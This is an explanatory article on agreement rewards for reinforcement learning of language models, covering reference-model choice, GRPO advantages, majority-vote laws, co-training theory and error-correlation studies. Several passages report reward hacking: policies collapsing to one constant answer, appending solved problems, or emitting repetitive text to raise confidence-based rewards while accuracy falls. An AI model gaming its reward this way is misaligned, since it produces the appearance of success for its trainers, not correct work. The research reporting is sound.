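# Choosing reference models for agreement rewards: family, size and checkpoint

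## What a reference model does in an agreement reward

Reinforcement learning makes language models better at reasoning. The model answers a question many times, a reward scores each answer, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scores usually come from an answer key or software tests, and researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But people have to write the answer key, which costs money, and there may be nobody who can write one for the hardest questions.

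An agreement reward uses another model's answers in place of an answer key. The model in training, the *policy*, earns a reward of 1 when its final answer matches the other model's and 0 when it doesn't. The other model is the *reference model*, and several reference models for one policy form a *reference pool*. The method is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer, but it is also dangerous because the policy learns whatever the reference answers, right or wrong. Someone training a Qwen model (Alibaba's line of open models) could use a Llama model from Meta, a bigger or smaller Qwen, or a copy of the same Qwen from a different stage of training as the reference.

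### The loop, step by step

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, use a plain version of the method, with two language models that share no weights and serve as each other's reference. For either of them, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of questions without answers (128 per model in their language runs).
2. Sample 12 responses to each question from the policy, with enough randomness that they differ, and extract the final answer from each.
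3. Sample 12 responses from the reference as well, and take its most frequent final answer as the *pseudo-label*, the answer that will count as correct. A tie goes to the answer that came up first.
4. Give each of the policy's responses a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
5. Rescale the 12 rewards against one another and update the policy.

Both models finish sampling before either updates. With three models, Yang and colleagues arrange them in a ring, so each takes its pseudo-label from one designated neighbour and the three never vote together. The literature somewhat loosely calls step 3 a majority vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the winning answer only needs more votes than any other, and may have well under half. No step compares the pseudo-label with the truth. The share of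 questions on which the pseudo-label is correct is the *reward accuracy*, which researchers can measure only on questions where they have the answer key.

Step 5 usually relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

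The group is the set of responses to one question. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the number. Two brakes sit on top. GRPO clips the change so that no single update moves the policy far, and a penalty holds the policy close to an earlier copy of itself. (Papers often call that copy the "reference policy", but in ordinary GRPO it has no say in the reward.)

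Rewards are compared only within a group, so a question provides no training signal when all 12 rewards are equal. This happens when the policy gives the same answer every time or when the pseudo-label matches none of its answers.

### One question with a right and a wrong pseudo-label

Yang and colleagues print a question from their training data: how many vertical asymptotes does the graph of y = 2/(x² + x − 6) have? The denominator factors into (x + 3)(x − 2), which is zero at two points, so the answer is 2. Suppose that 8 of the policy's 12 responses end in "2" and the other 4 in "1". (The split is invented for the arithmetic.)

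If the reference votes for "2", eight responses earn 1 and four earn 0. The mean is 8/12, or 0.667, and the standard deviation is √(8 × 4)/12, or 0.471. Each "2" gets an advantage of (1 − 0.667)/0.471 = +0.71, and each "1" gets (0 − 0.667)/0.471 = −1.41.

Now let the reference vote for "1". The rewards swap, the mean drops to 0.333 and the standard deviation stays where it was.

| Pseudo-label | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each "2" (8 responses) | Advantage of each "1" (4 responses) |
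|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" (correct) | 0.667 | 0.471 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| "1" (wrong) | 0.333 | 0.471 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

If the pseudo-label is wrong instead of right, the numbers are the same with the signs reversed. Yang and colleagues derive the general rule for a question with one right and one wrong answer. If C of K responses are right, the update moves the log-odds of the right answer by √(C(K − C))/K, upward under a correct pseudo-label and downward under a wrong one. With 8 of 12 responses right, the change is 0.47 in either direction, so the policy's lean towards the right answer does not reduce the effect of a wrong label.

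Voting on the policy's own answers would have worked better here, because it would have produced the correct answer, "2". If eight responses had said "1" and four had said "2", the policy's own vote would have been wrong, but a correct reference would have given each of the four correct responses +1.41. The second model is there for cases like this, where the policy's most common answer is wrong.

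With more than two different answers, the mirror image is no longer exact. Suppose eight responses answer "2", three answer "1" and one answers "0". A wrong pseudo-label of "1" then gives each of the three an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other nine −0.58. But if the reference answers "3", which the policy never does, all 12 rewards are 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. So a reference's error does harm on a question only if the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer.

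The worked example also makes a single bad label look worse than it is, because a batch holds many questions and they all update the same weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that a question's own part of the update accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in its output, on Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 questions. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority label was wrong on 76. By their first-order estimate, the rest of the batch outweighed the bad labels on 82% of those 76, so the whole update still raised the chance of a correct answer on them.

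This works only while the errors push the update in different directions. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, the update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by one rule for every question (penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones), the direction changed. Their tests used a model's own votes and artificial flips rather than an outside reference, and they compared single updates; over a full run, training on true answers still finished ahead. Even so, the result suggests that a reference's errors do more harm when they follow the same pattern across questions than when they are scattered.

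### When the policy is its own reference

The simplest way to get a pseudo-label is to use the policy's own samples instead of a second model. This is called *self-rewarding* training, and three such methods often serve as baselines.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the majority-vote version. It samples 64 responses per question from the policy, takes the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label and trains on 32 of the responses. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model's score on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 12.9% to 40.2% after training on those same questions without their answers. RENT, proposed in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ignores final answers and rewards low entropy, so the reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates for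 each next word-piece. Intuitor (Zhao and colleagues) also rewards confidence, but measures it as the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform spread over the whole vocabulary.

All three rewards can work well for a while, but they measure consistency or confidence, and a model can raise both without being right more often. *Collapse* is a late fall in accuracy while the reward stays high, because the policy has settled on consistent but wrong or degenerate answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw an extreme form of it under a majority-vote reward. The reward jumped just as accuracy on held-out questions fell, and afterwards the model produced near-random text followed by the same answer, almost regardless of the question. They point out that this policy is optimal for the reward, since a model that gives the same answer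 to everything always agrees with its own majority vote.

The same outcome can also develop more slowly, one question at a time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the policy towards whichever answer it already favours, right or wrong. According to *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), even a slight lead for a wrong answer can grow early in training, since each update makes that answer more common and the next vote more lopsided. Once all the samples agree, the advantages are zero and the question no longer changes the policy, so the error remains unless updates from other questions correct it.

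Sampling more answers doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's error into sampling error and the bias of the model's true majority. A larger sample reduces the sampling error, but the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several filters on the vote that reduce the problem, but notes that the reward remains tied to the policy's own answers. Confidence rewards fail differently. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, describe repetitive strings that score well because the next word is easy to predict.

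Wilson and colleagues limit their finding that wrong votes mostly cancel to errors that are sparse and particular to single questions. They expect self-labelling to fail on widely held misconceptions, or on questions repeated so often that the errors accumulate. Long runs over a fixed set of questions look a lot like the second case, so wrong votes may not cancel there.

### What makes a good reference

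A reference from outside the policy breaks the loop only if it has something the policy lacks. *Competence* is how often its pseudo-label is right, which is the reward accuracy. *Independence* is how far its mistakes differ from the policy's. Researchers measure this with an *error correlation*, which is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always go wrong on the same questions. Two models can also miss the same question with different wrong answers, as in the example above, and the agreement reward then does much less damage.

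Three choices affect these qualities.

- Family: a *model family* is one developer's line of models, with a common architecture, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces) and much of the same pretraining data. Crossing to another family changes nearly all of that at once.
- Checkpoint: the reference can start from the same base weights as the policy and differ only in its later training. It may be a *separately trained copy*, which receives its own updates, or a *moving-average reference*, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. Zhang and colleagues take the second course and reuse the copy that GRPO already keeps for its penalty, which saves them from holding another model in memory.
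- Size: the reference can be larger or smaller than the policy, within the family or outside it.

References also differ in whether they change during training. A *frozen* reference keeps the same weights. It takes little compute, because one round of sampling yields pseudo-labels for the entire run, and the policy's drift can't affect it. But it never improves, so a policy that overtakes it keeps learning from a weaker model's mistakes. Freezing also doesn't make the reference independent of the policy. *When Models Judge Themselves* reports cases in which a frozen judge gave a high score to a wrong answer the policy already favoured, and training continued in the wrong direction.

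A *co-trained* reference is updated along with the policy, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, so its labels can improve during training. However, it requires training a second model, and the two models may become more alike as they learn from each other's labels, losing the difference that made them useful. A moving-average reference falls between a frozen reference and a co-trained one, since it changes only by following the policy.

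Zhao and colleagues rewarded a policy with confidence scores from a fixed base model. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its response, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen with a scorer that updated along with the policy. The result is probably weak evidence against frozen references in agreement rewards, because those rewards depend only on the final answer, so padding a response earns nothing.

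The most competent reference model available is often not the one whose errors are most independent of the policy's. The strongest may be closely related to the policy, such as a larger model from the same developer, while a less related model may make different errors but also many more of them. As a made-up example, suppose the policy's usual answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. Reference A, a larger model from the same family, is right on 70, but 28 of its 30 misses are on questions the policy also misses. Reference B is right on only 55, but its errors are unrelated to the policy's, so it is right on 22 of the 40 questions the policy misses.

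B can correct the policy on 22 questions and A on only 12, but B also gives wrong labels on 27 questions the policy had right, compared with 2 for A. A has much higher reward accuracy, 70 to 55, but its answer may match the policy's wrong answer on as many as 28 questions. Whether B's extra corrections outweigh its 27 wrong labels depends on how often the policy samples the same wrong answers as B and whether B's mistakes push the weights in the same direction across questions, neither of which a benchmark score measures.

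## What theory says about accuracy against independence

The example above compared references A and B question by question, which requires an answer key. Theory uses a few averages instead. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for how often the majority answer of several models is right. Yang and colleagues give equations for how training on such labels affects a policy.

### A voting law with four inputs

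Liu studies a panel of models that each answer a question once, without seeing one another's work, and the most frequent answer wins. Liu's main use for the panel is picking answers rather than training. If the panel serves as a reference pool, though, the same formula gives the reward accuracy. It needs four numbers:

- M, the number of models in the pool
- a, their mean accuracy
- ρ, their error correlation, averaged over all pairs
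- s, the probability that a model, when it is wrong, gives the one popular wrong answer that other erring models also tend to give

Errors correlate in Liu's setup because some questions are harder than others. For each question, Liu draws a probability p from the Beta distribution Beta(ak, (1 − a)k), which has mean a and a spread controlled by k. Every model answers that question correctly with probability p. When k is small, p is usually close to 0 or 1, so the models mostly succeed or fail together. As k grows, p stays closer to a, and the errors become almost unrelated.

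The variance of p is a(1 − a)/(k + 1), and the variance of one model's right-or-wrong outcome is a(1 − a). The correlation ρ between two models is the ratio of these, 1/(k + 1), so k = 1/ρ − 1. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same relation for votes among several reasoning paths.

A model that answers wrongly gives the popular wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise some wrong answer that no other model gives. The *shared-error floor* is the rate at which the whole pool agrees on the same wrong answer:

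floor = s^M × [b(b + 1)…(b + M − 1)] / [k(k + 1)…(k + M − 1)], with b = (1 − a)k

The fraction is the probability that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they all pick the popular wrong answer. No agreement signal can detect these cases, because the models agree just as completely as they do when all of them are right.

For the accuracy of the vote, let C be the number of models that are right. C follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is the ordinary binomial averaged over the Beta-distributed p. Let A be the number of the M − C wrong models that give the popular wrong answer. The vote is right if at least one model is right and the popular wrong answer doesn't get more votes:

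accuracy = sum over c from 1 to M of P(C = c) × P(A ≤ c)

With three models, this reduces to P(C ≥ 2) + P(C = 1) × (1 − s²). The majority answer is always correct when two or three models are correct. If only one model is correct, it is outvoted when the other two agree, which happens with probability s². Otherwise all three answers differ, and Liu scores that tie as correct.

### What lower correlation is worth

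Liu doesn't use the formula to weigh accuracy against correlation, but we can with a little arithmetic. Our example has three references and s = 0.5, close to the 0.49 that Liu measured for the most popular wrong answer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The values of ρ are Liu's averages for one model sampled repeatedly (0.68) and for models from different families (0.47).

With a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.68, k is 0.471, and three, two, one or none of the references are right with probabilities 0.597, 0.108, 0.093 and 0.202. The accuracy is therefore 0.597 + 0.108 + 0.75 × 0.093 = 0.775. The table repeats this calculation for two other pools and shows what happens if the trainer breaks three-way ties at random.

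| Mean accuracy a | Error correlation ρ | Accuracy, ties scored as correct | Accuracy, ties broken at random | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.823 | 0.752 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.742 | 0.653 | 0.027 |

At equal accuracy, the less correlated pool is better in every column. But if its references are ten points less accurate, it is worse than the correlated pool and even has a higher floor. Under Liu's scoring, the drop in correlation from 0.68 to 0.47 compensates for about six points of accuracy (a pool with a = 0.64 and ρ = 0.47 also reaches 0.775). With random tie-breaking, it compensates for only a little over two points.

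The tie rule matters this much because small pools tie often. In the extreme case, a pool of two with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.47, Liu's formula gives 0.81 because it counts the pool as right when either model is right. In practice, someone has to choose between conflicting answers, and choosing at random brings the accuracy back to exactly 0.70, the accuracy of one model. A trainer could also skip the questions on which all three references differ. The label would then be right on 85%, 87% and 80% of the remaining questions for the three rows of the table, in the same order as before, but between a sixth and a quarter of the questions would be lost.

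Independence helps more when wrong models give different answers. If every wrong model gives the same wrong answer (s = 1, as on a yes/no question), lowering ρ from 0.68 to 0.47 raises the first pool's accuracy only from 0.705 to 0.716. If no two wrong models ever agree (s = 0), accuracy rises from 0.798 to 0.859 under Liu's tie rule. On questions with two possible answers, independence can also lower accuracy. Three models that are each right 40% of the time, with independent errors, produce a majority that is right only 35% of the time.

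Independence makes up for ten points of accuracy only if the references' errors are almost completely uncorrelated. With random tie-breaking, three references at a = 0.6 and ρ = 0 reach 0.72, roughly level with the 0.728 of the correlated pool at a = 0.7. Liu found a much higher correlation across families, 0.47.

Adding more references does little to change this. *Odds Law* (2026) compares correlated and independent committees by how much the share of correct votes varies. It finds that n voters with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.47, three references are equivalent to about 1.5 independent voters, and any number of them to at most about 2.1. On two-way questions with a = 0.7, Liu's difficulty model gives a majority-vote accuracy of 0.70 with one reference, 0.716 with three and about 0.73 with an unlimited number, because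 the majority is usually wrong on questions where p is below one half, however many models vote.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) replaces the Beta distribution with a hidden normal variable that all the models share. As with the Beta distribution, the panel's error in the large-panel limit falls to zero as the correlation does, and at full correlation the panel is no better than one member.

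### How well the law fits

Liu tested the law on a four-model panel from different families and seven benchmarks, measuring the inputs on each benchmark and fitting nothing to the panel's actual accuracy. The mean error was 0.028 for the accuracy of the vote and 0.009 for the floor. Those figures come from a fuller version of the law than the one above. A single s assumes one popular wrong answer, while a question with ten options can have several, so Liu measured how the wrong answers split among up to six popular ones. With the single s, the mean errors are 0.055 and 0.046. (Using the GPQA split in the table above lowers the three accuracies in the ties-scored-as-correct column to 0.767, 0.810 and 0.726, so their order holds.)

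The predicted accuracy was above the measured one on all seven benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. The gap was tiny on easy sets, but Liu predicted 0.531 and measured 0.433 on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, and predicted 0.756 and measured 0.700 on AIME 2024. Liu attributes the gaps to noise in small samples and to the simplifying assumption that each question has a single difficulty, and the measured values do fall inside the law's 90% intervals. Scoring ties as correct probably contributes too, since panels tie most on hard questions. On a second panel of stronger models, however, the largest error was an underestimate (0.791 predicted against 0.900 measured on AIME 2024).

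As a share of all questions, the floor was 0.004 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 0.030 on GPQA, and 0.143 on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test. It is much larger as a share of the questions on which the panel is unanimous. On GPQA, the panel agreed unanimously on only 13% of questions and was wrong on 23% of those, so a trainer who kept only unanimous labels to be safe would still train on many wrong answers.

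Liu read through the six unanimous GPQA errors. Two were correct answers that the grader rejected because of their format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption. On one chemistry question, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram.

Using the law to choose references requires questions with an answer key, because a, ρ and s all refer to correctness. The vote itself needs no labels. Liu estimates that a few hundred questions are enough, and found that the split of wrong answers measured on one benchmark can be used on another without making the predictions less accurate. But a and ρ have to be measured in the target domain, which is awkward if the agreement reward is being used because nobody can write the answers.

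The other limit is the assumption that on any given question every model has the same chance of being right. This assumption fails for a pool in which one model is strong at algebra and another at geometry, or for a pool with one much stronger member. Liu notes that when the members are very unequal, the vote doesn't beat the best of them. The law also leaves out the policy, so it can predict how good the labels are but not whether training on them improves a policy.

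### What a policy does with the labels

Yang and colleagues follow the policy on a single question through training. They treat all wrong answers as one, so the model's state on that question is one number, p, its probability of answering correctly. They start from the log-odds rule given with the earlier worked example, average it over the random sampling, take very small steps, and leave out GRPO's clipping and penalty.

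For a self-rewarding policy the result is

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) × E[sign(C − K/2) × √(C(K − C))/K]

where η is the learning rate, C is the number of right answers among the K sampled responses, E is the average over the random sampling, and the sign is positive when the majority is right. An outcome with 8 right and 4 wrong pushes p up exactly as hard as an outcome with 4 right and 8 wrong pushes it down. The first of these outcomes is more likely whenever p is above 1/2, and the same goes for every such pair. So the policy drifts to p = 1 from any start above 1/2 and to p = 0 from any start below it. Yang and colleagues call these dynamics self-confirming.

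With a reference, the correctness of the label no longer depends on the policy's own samples, and the average splits into a product:

dp/dt = q(p) × φ(p_ref)

Here q(p) = η p(1 − p) × E[√(C(K − C))/K], which is always positive. The factor φ is 2V − 1, where V is the probability that the reference's majority vote is right, so φ runs from −1 to 1 and changes sign when p_ref crosses 1/2. The direction in which the policy moves therefore depends only on the reference, and the policy's state affects only how fast it moves.

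Yang and colleagues don't spell this out, but these equations imply that if p_ref never changes, the policy ends up with the reference's favoured answer on every question, even on questions it originally got right. Its final accuracy therefore equals the reference's. In the earlier example, a policy that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 would finish with 70 under reference A and 55 under reference B, even though B's errors are unrelated to the policy's. With one frozen reference, independence can only help through things the equations omit, such as a variety of wrong answers, or if training stops before the policy has fully copied the reference.

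In a co-trained pair, A and B, each model is the other's reference:

dp_A/dt = q(p_A) × φ(p_B)
dp_B/dt = q(p_B) × φ(p_A)

If A and B both start above 1/2, both rise to 1, and if both start below, both fall to 0. If A starts below 1/2 and B above, B's votes raise A and A's votes lower B until one of them crosses 1/2. Both are then on the same side and stay there, so the outcome depends on which crosses first.

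Under Yang and colleagues' Theorem 1, the two starting probabilities determine which model crosses 1/2. Both models end up right if the probabilities sum to more than 1, and wrong if they sum to less than 1. The proof uses a function F that is symmetric about 1/2 and increases with distance from it, and shows that F(p_A) − F(p_B) never changes during training. The model that starts further from 1/2 therefore cannot reach it first.

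The condition p_A + p_B > 1 means that the average of the two probabilities is above 1/2. In this theoretical model, co-training leads to the answer that would win a majority vote over one large sample, half from each model.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of training two models together with an extreme case. Model A starts with an accuracy of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, and model B starts with the reverse, so each averages 0.55. If each model trains alone, its accuracy rises to 1 on the half where it starts above 1/2 and falls to 0 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. If they train together, both end at 1.0, because their starting accuracies sum to 1.1 on every question.

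### Cases where co-training loses

The result reverses if the models start at 0.8 and 0.1 instead, again swapped on the other half of the questions. Their strengths are just as complementary, but the sum is 0.9 on every question, so co-training takes both models to zero. Each would have ended at 0.5 overall if trained alone. Complementary strengths help only if the model that is right is further from 1/2 than the model that is wrong.

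The table lists where the policy ends up for several starting points. The frozen column assumes that the reference votes afresh at every step.

| Policy starts at | Reference starts at | Self-rewarding | Frozen reference | Co-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | right | wrong | right |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | wrong | right | right |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | wrong | right | wrong |
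| 0.7 | 0.45 | right | wrong | right |

A policy that answers correctly with probability 0.7 does better alone than with a reference at 0.2, which pulls the policy below 1/2 before the policy can raise the reference. If the policy starts at 0.2 and the reference at 0.55, it's better to freeze the reference, because it is barely right and would otherwise learn the policy's confident wrong answer. With the policy at 0.7 and the reference at 0.45, it's better to let the reference learn, since the policy corrects it before it does much damage.

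The results for frozen references with accuracy 0.55 and 0.45 also depend on resampling. To save compute, a trainer may instead draw one set of samples from the reference and store the labels. With 12 samples, a reference with accuracy 0.55 produces a correct majority about 63% of the time, so a stored label has about a 37% chance of being wrong for the entire run.

Yang and colleagues correctly describe the theorem as enlarging the region of starting points from which both models end up right. If the starting points are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, both models end up right a quarter of the time when trained alone and half the time when co-trained. But the region where both end up wrong also grows from a quarter to a half, and the cases in which exactly one model is right disappear. Average accuracy is one half either way, and also with a frozen reference, so the theorem doesn't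 show that co-training is better on average. It gives a condition for that: when the two models disagree, the one that is right has to be more decisive more often than not. Whether real models meet this condition is an empirical question.

### Many wrong answers

Lumping all the wrong answers together sets the bar for self-rewarding too high. If a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% each, p is below 1/2 and falls to zero under the equations. But a majority vote compares the answers individually, and the right answer is ahead of each wrong one. Training would therefore favour it, as *PowerFlow* (2026) proves for any finite number of answers if sampling noise is ignored.

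Lumping all wrong answers together also exaggerates the harm from a wrong reference. In the equations, a wrong label rewards every wrong response, but in practice it rewards only those that make the same mistake. Independent errors therefore help a single policy because they are less likely to match, which is also why a low s is valuable in Liu's law. A version of Theorem 1 with several wrong answers would probably be more favorable to references from another family than the original, though Yang and colleagues don't derive one.

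Sampling noise blurs the boundaries as well. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied self-rewarding with many answers and found that the outcome on each question is settled in a short early race between the leading answers. In the simplest version, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the probability that the runner-up overtakes the leader is

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ(gap / (σ√η))

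where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the initial difference between the two scores, η is the effective step size and σ is a noise constant that the theory supplies. Larger steps mean more noise and more upsets. In their illustration, with eight samples per step, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Once an answer's probability had reached 95%, it was safe: none of the 1,792 such questions that they kept training ever changed its answer.

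In a real network, the answers' scores all depend on the same weights. An update that lowers a third answer's score also lowers the score of whichever of the two leading answers the network ties to it more closely, so the answer that starts ahead can lose even without bad luck. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. When they trained three models on multiple-choice questions, a formula that ignored spillover fitted the outcomes only if they inflated the step size by a factor of 12 to 40. Yang and colleagues' equations also give each question its own independent score, so their sharp line at p_A + p_B = 1 is likely to be blurred and shifted in practice. Hwang and colleagues cover only self-rewarding with one-token answers.

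### Questions that teach one another

Both the Co-RL equations and the majority-vote proofs treat each question as if it trained alone, but training on one question also affects the others. Yang and colleagues go through their training questions only twice, so each question contributes two updates of its own, far too few to raise p from 0.2 to 1. If a policy converges on a question's answer, nearly all of the change has to come from training on other questions. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that a question's own part of an update matters little.

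The self-confirming result can fail when learning transfers between questions. If training on each question could only amplify that question's majority answer, a policy's accuracy after training could never exceed its majority-vote accuracy before training. Wilson and colleagues point out that Zuo and colleagues' TTRL exceeded that limit on MATH-500. In Wilson and colleagues' own runs, wrong majority answers on questions outside the training set became right about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. Theorem 1 probably describes types of question better than individual questions, with p standing for a model's usual reliability on a type.

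Wilson and colleagues also have a formula for when wrong labels cancel across a batch. Let R be the size of the sideways push from wrong labels, relative to the update that true labels would give. In simplified notation:

R² = ε h² × [1 + (εB − 1)u] / [1 + (B − 1)v]

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong label. The factor h compares the typical size of one wrong label's sideways push with the size of one question's true update. The term u measures how much the errors from different questions push in a common direction, and v measures the same for the true updates.

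On Qwen3-4B, Wilson and colleagues measured v at about 0.022, and u for majority-vote errors was too small to tell from random noise. With 30% of labels wrong, h = 1 and u = 0, R falls from 0.21 at a batch size of 256 to 0.11 at 1,024, because a larger batch averages out the errors. If the errors were as aligned as the true updates (u = v), R would not fall below 0.30 at any batch size.

Errors can be related in two ways. Liu's ρ compares two models on the same question, while u compares the errors of one set of labels on different questions. A reference from another family could score well on ρ and badly on u, for example if it always reports a quantity in a unit that the answer key doesn't use. Wilson and colleagues measured u for models that label their own questions, not for an outside reference.

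### Unequal learning rates and models that grow alike

Theorem 1 assumes that both models learn at the same rate, but there is no reason to expect this of models that differ in size or family. If their rates are η_A and η_B, the same equations show that F(p_A)/η_A − F(p_B)/η_B stays constant (with the learning rate taken out of F), so the slower learner has more influence on the outcome. In the limit where the reference is frozen, its learning rate is zero and the other model adopts its answer whenever the two disagree.

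When K = 3, F has a simple form. With the policy at 0.2 and the reference at 0.55, the reference has to learn about 50 times more slowly than the policy for the pair to end up right. With the policy at 0.7 and the reference at 0.2, the reference has to learn nearly three times faster than the policy. Choosing the learning rate therefore amounts to choosing how much to trust the reference, though these numbers hold only for one question with one wrong answer.

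The independence of a co-trained pool also changes during training. Liu's law treats ρ as fixed, but in Theorem 1 two co-trained models end up agreeing on every question unless their starting points sum to exactly 1. Their error correlation on the questions they train on goes to 1, and at ρ = 1 the law makes the pool no better than a single member. For older kinds of classifier, *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) analyses why two learners that label data for each other stop improving after a number of rounds. Yang and colleagues observed that two models from the same family quickly came to agree on most answers, while models from different families disagreed for longer. Neither the law nor the theorem accounts for how fast a pool loses its differences, though that speed limits how long its labels can keep correcting the policy.

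## How far models share their errors, by family, base and size

Liu's law takes the error correlation as an input. Measuring it requires many models' answers to the same questions, which public leaderboards already store. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two of these collections in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They took 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that also covers proprietary models.

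### How often two models give the same wrong answer

For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched. If the models picked wrong options at random, they would match on 12.7% of these questions on Hugging Face and a third on HELM. The actual averages were 42.3% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Every pair on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

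Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that every pair among 37 models gave more matching wrong answers on MMLU-Pro than expected by chance. The smallest excess was 2.97 standard deviations and the median was 13.15. These values grow with the number of questions, so they show that the overlap is real but not how large it is. When Bradley grouped the models by their shared errors, Anthropic's models formed one cluster and Meta's Llama models another.

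Developer names don't reliably predict how often a particular pair of models will make the same errors, though. On HELM, two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which makes sense because Meta built one of them, a vision model, from the language-only line that includes the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two.

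### Company, architecture and size

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which features of a pair predict a high match rate. The first row of the table gives the match rate for a pair from different companies, with different architectures and average values for everything else. The other rows give how much each feature adds to that rate, per standard deviation in the case of size and accuracy.

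| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Larger difference in size | −0.022 | no data |
| One model more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Extra effect when both are more accurate | +0.023 | +0.026 |

On Hugging Face, two average models with the same company and architecture give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions they both get wrong. If the company and the architecture both differ, the rate drops to about 40%, which is three times the chance rate. Switching to another family therefore removes only about a third of the agreement above chance. Many of the Hugging Face models are versions that individuals fine-tuned from a developer's base model, so many pairs with the same architecture probably also share the same base weights.

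Size has a small effect. When two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about two percentage points less often if the difference in their sizes is one standard deviation larger than average. Each model's own size has a coefficient close to zero once the regression includes accuracy, so a large model doesn't share more errors just because it is large.

The regression explains 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Kim and colleagues report tiny standard errors, which are probably too small because each Hugging Face model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs. The collection starts from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, so it provides little evidence about weak ones.

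### More accurate models share more errors

Accuracy matters more than it first appears from the table, because the two accuracy effects add up. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match on about 14 points more of their joint errors, six times the effect of sharing a company. On Hugging Face, the increase is only 5 points, but it reaches about 14 when both models are two standard deviations above average, which equals the effect of sharing both company and architecture. Two very accurate models from unrelated developers may therefore match on errors as often as two average models from one family. Pairs with one strong and one weak model match slightly less than average pairs.

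The most accurate reference models are also the ones whose mistakes coincide most, which makes choosing one difficult. Part of this pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their joint errors fall on hard questions, many of which have one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure doesn't account for this, and that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others.

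Some of the models' shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer keys. On MMLU-Pro, all 37 of Bradley's models missed the same 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Agreeing on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong does no harm in training. But Bradley considers such questions exceptional, so they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

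Raw agreement also rises with accuracy for a purely arithmetical reason. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. If each is right 50% of the time, both are right on 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes this into account, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

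CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average over the questions. The chance agreement on questions with n options is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

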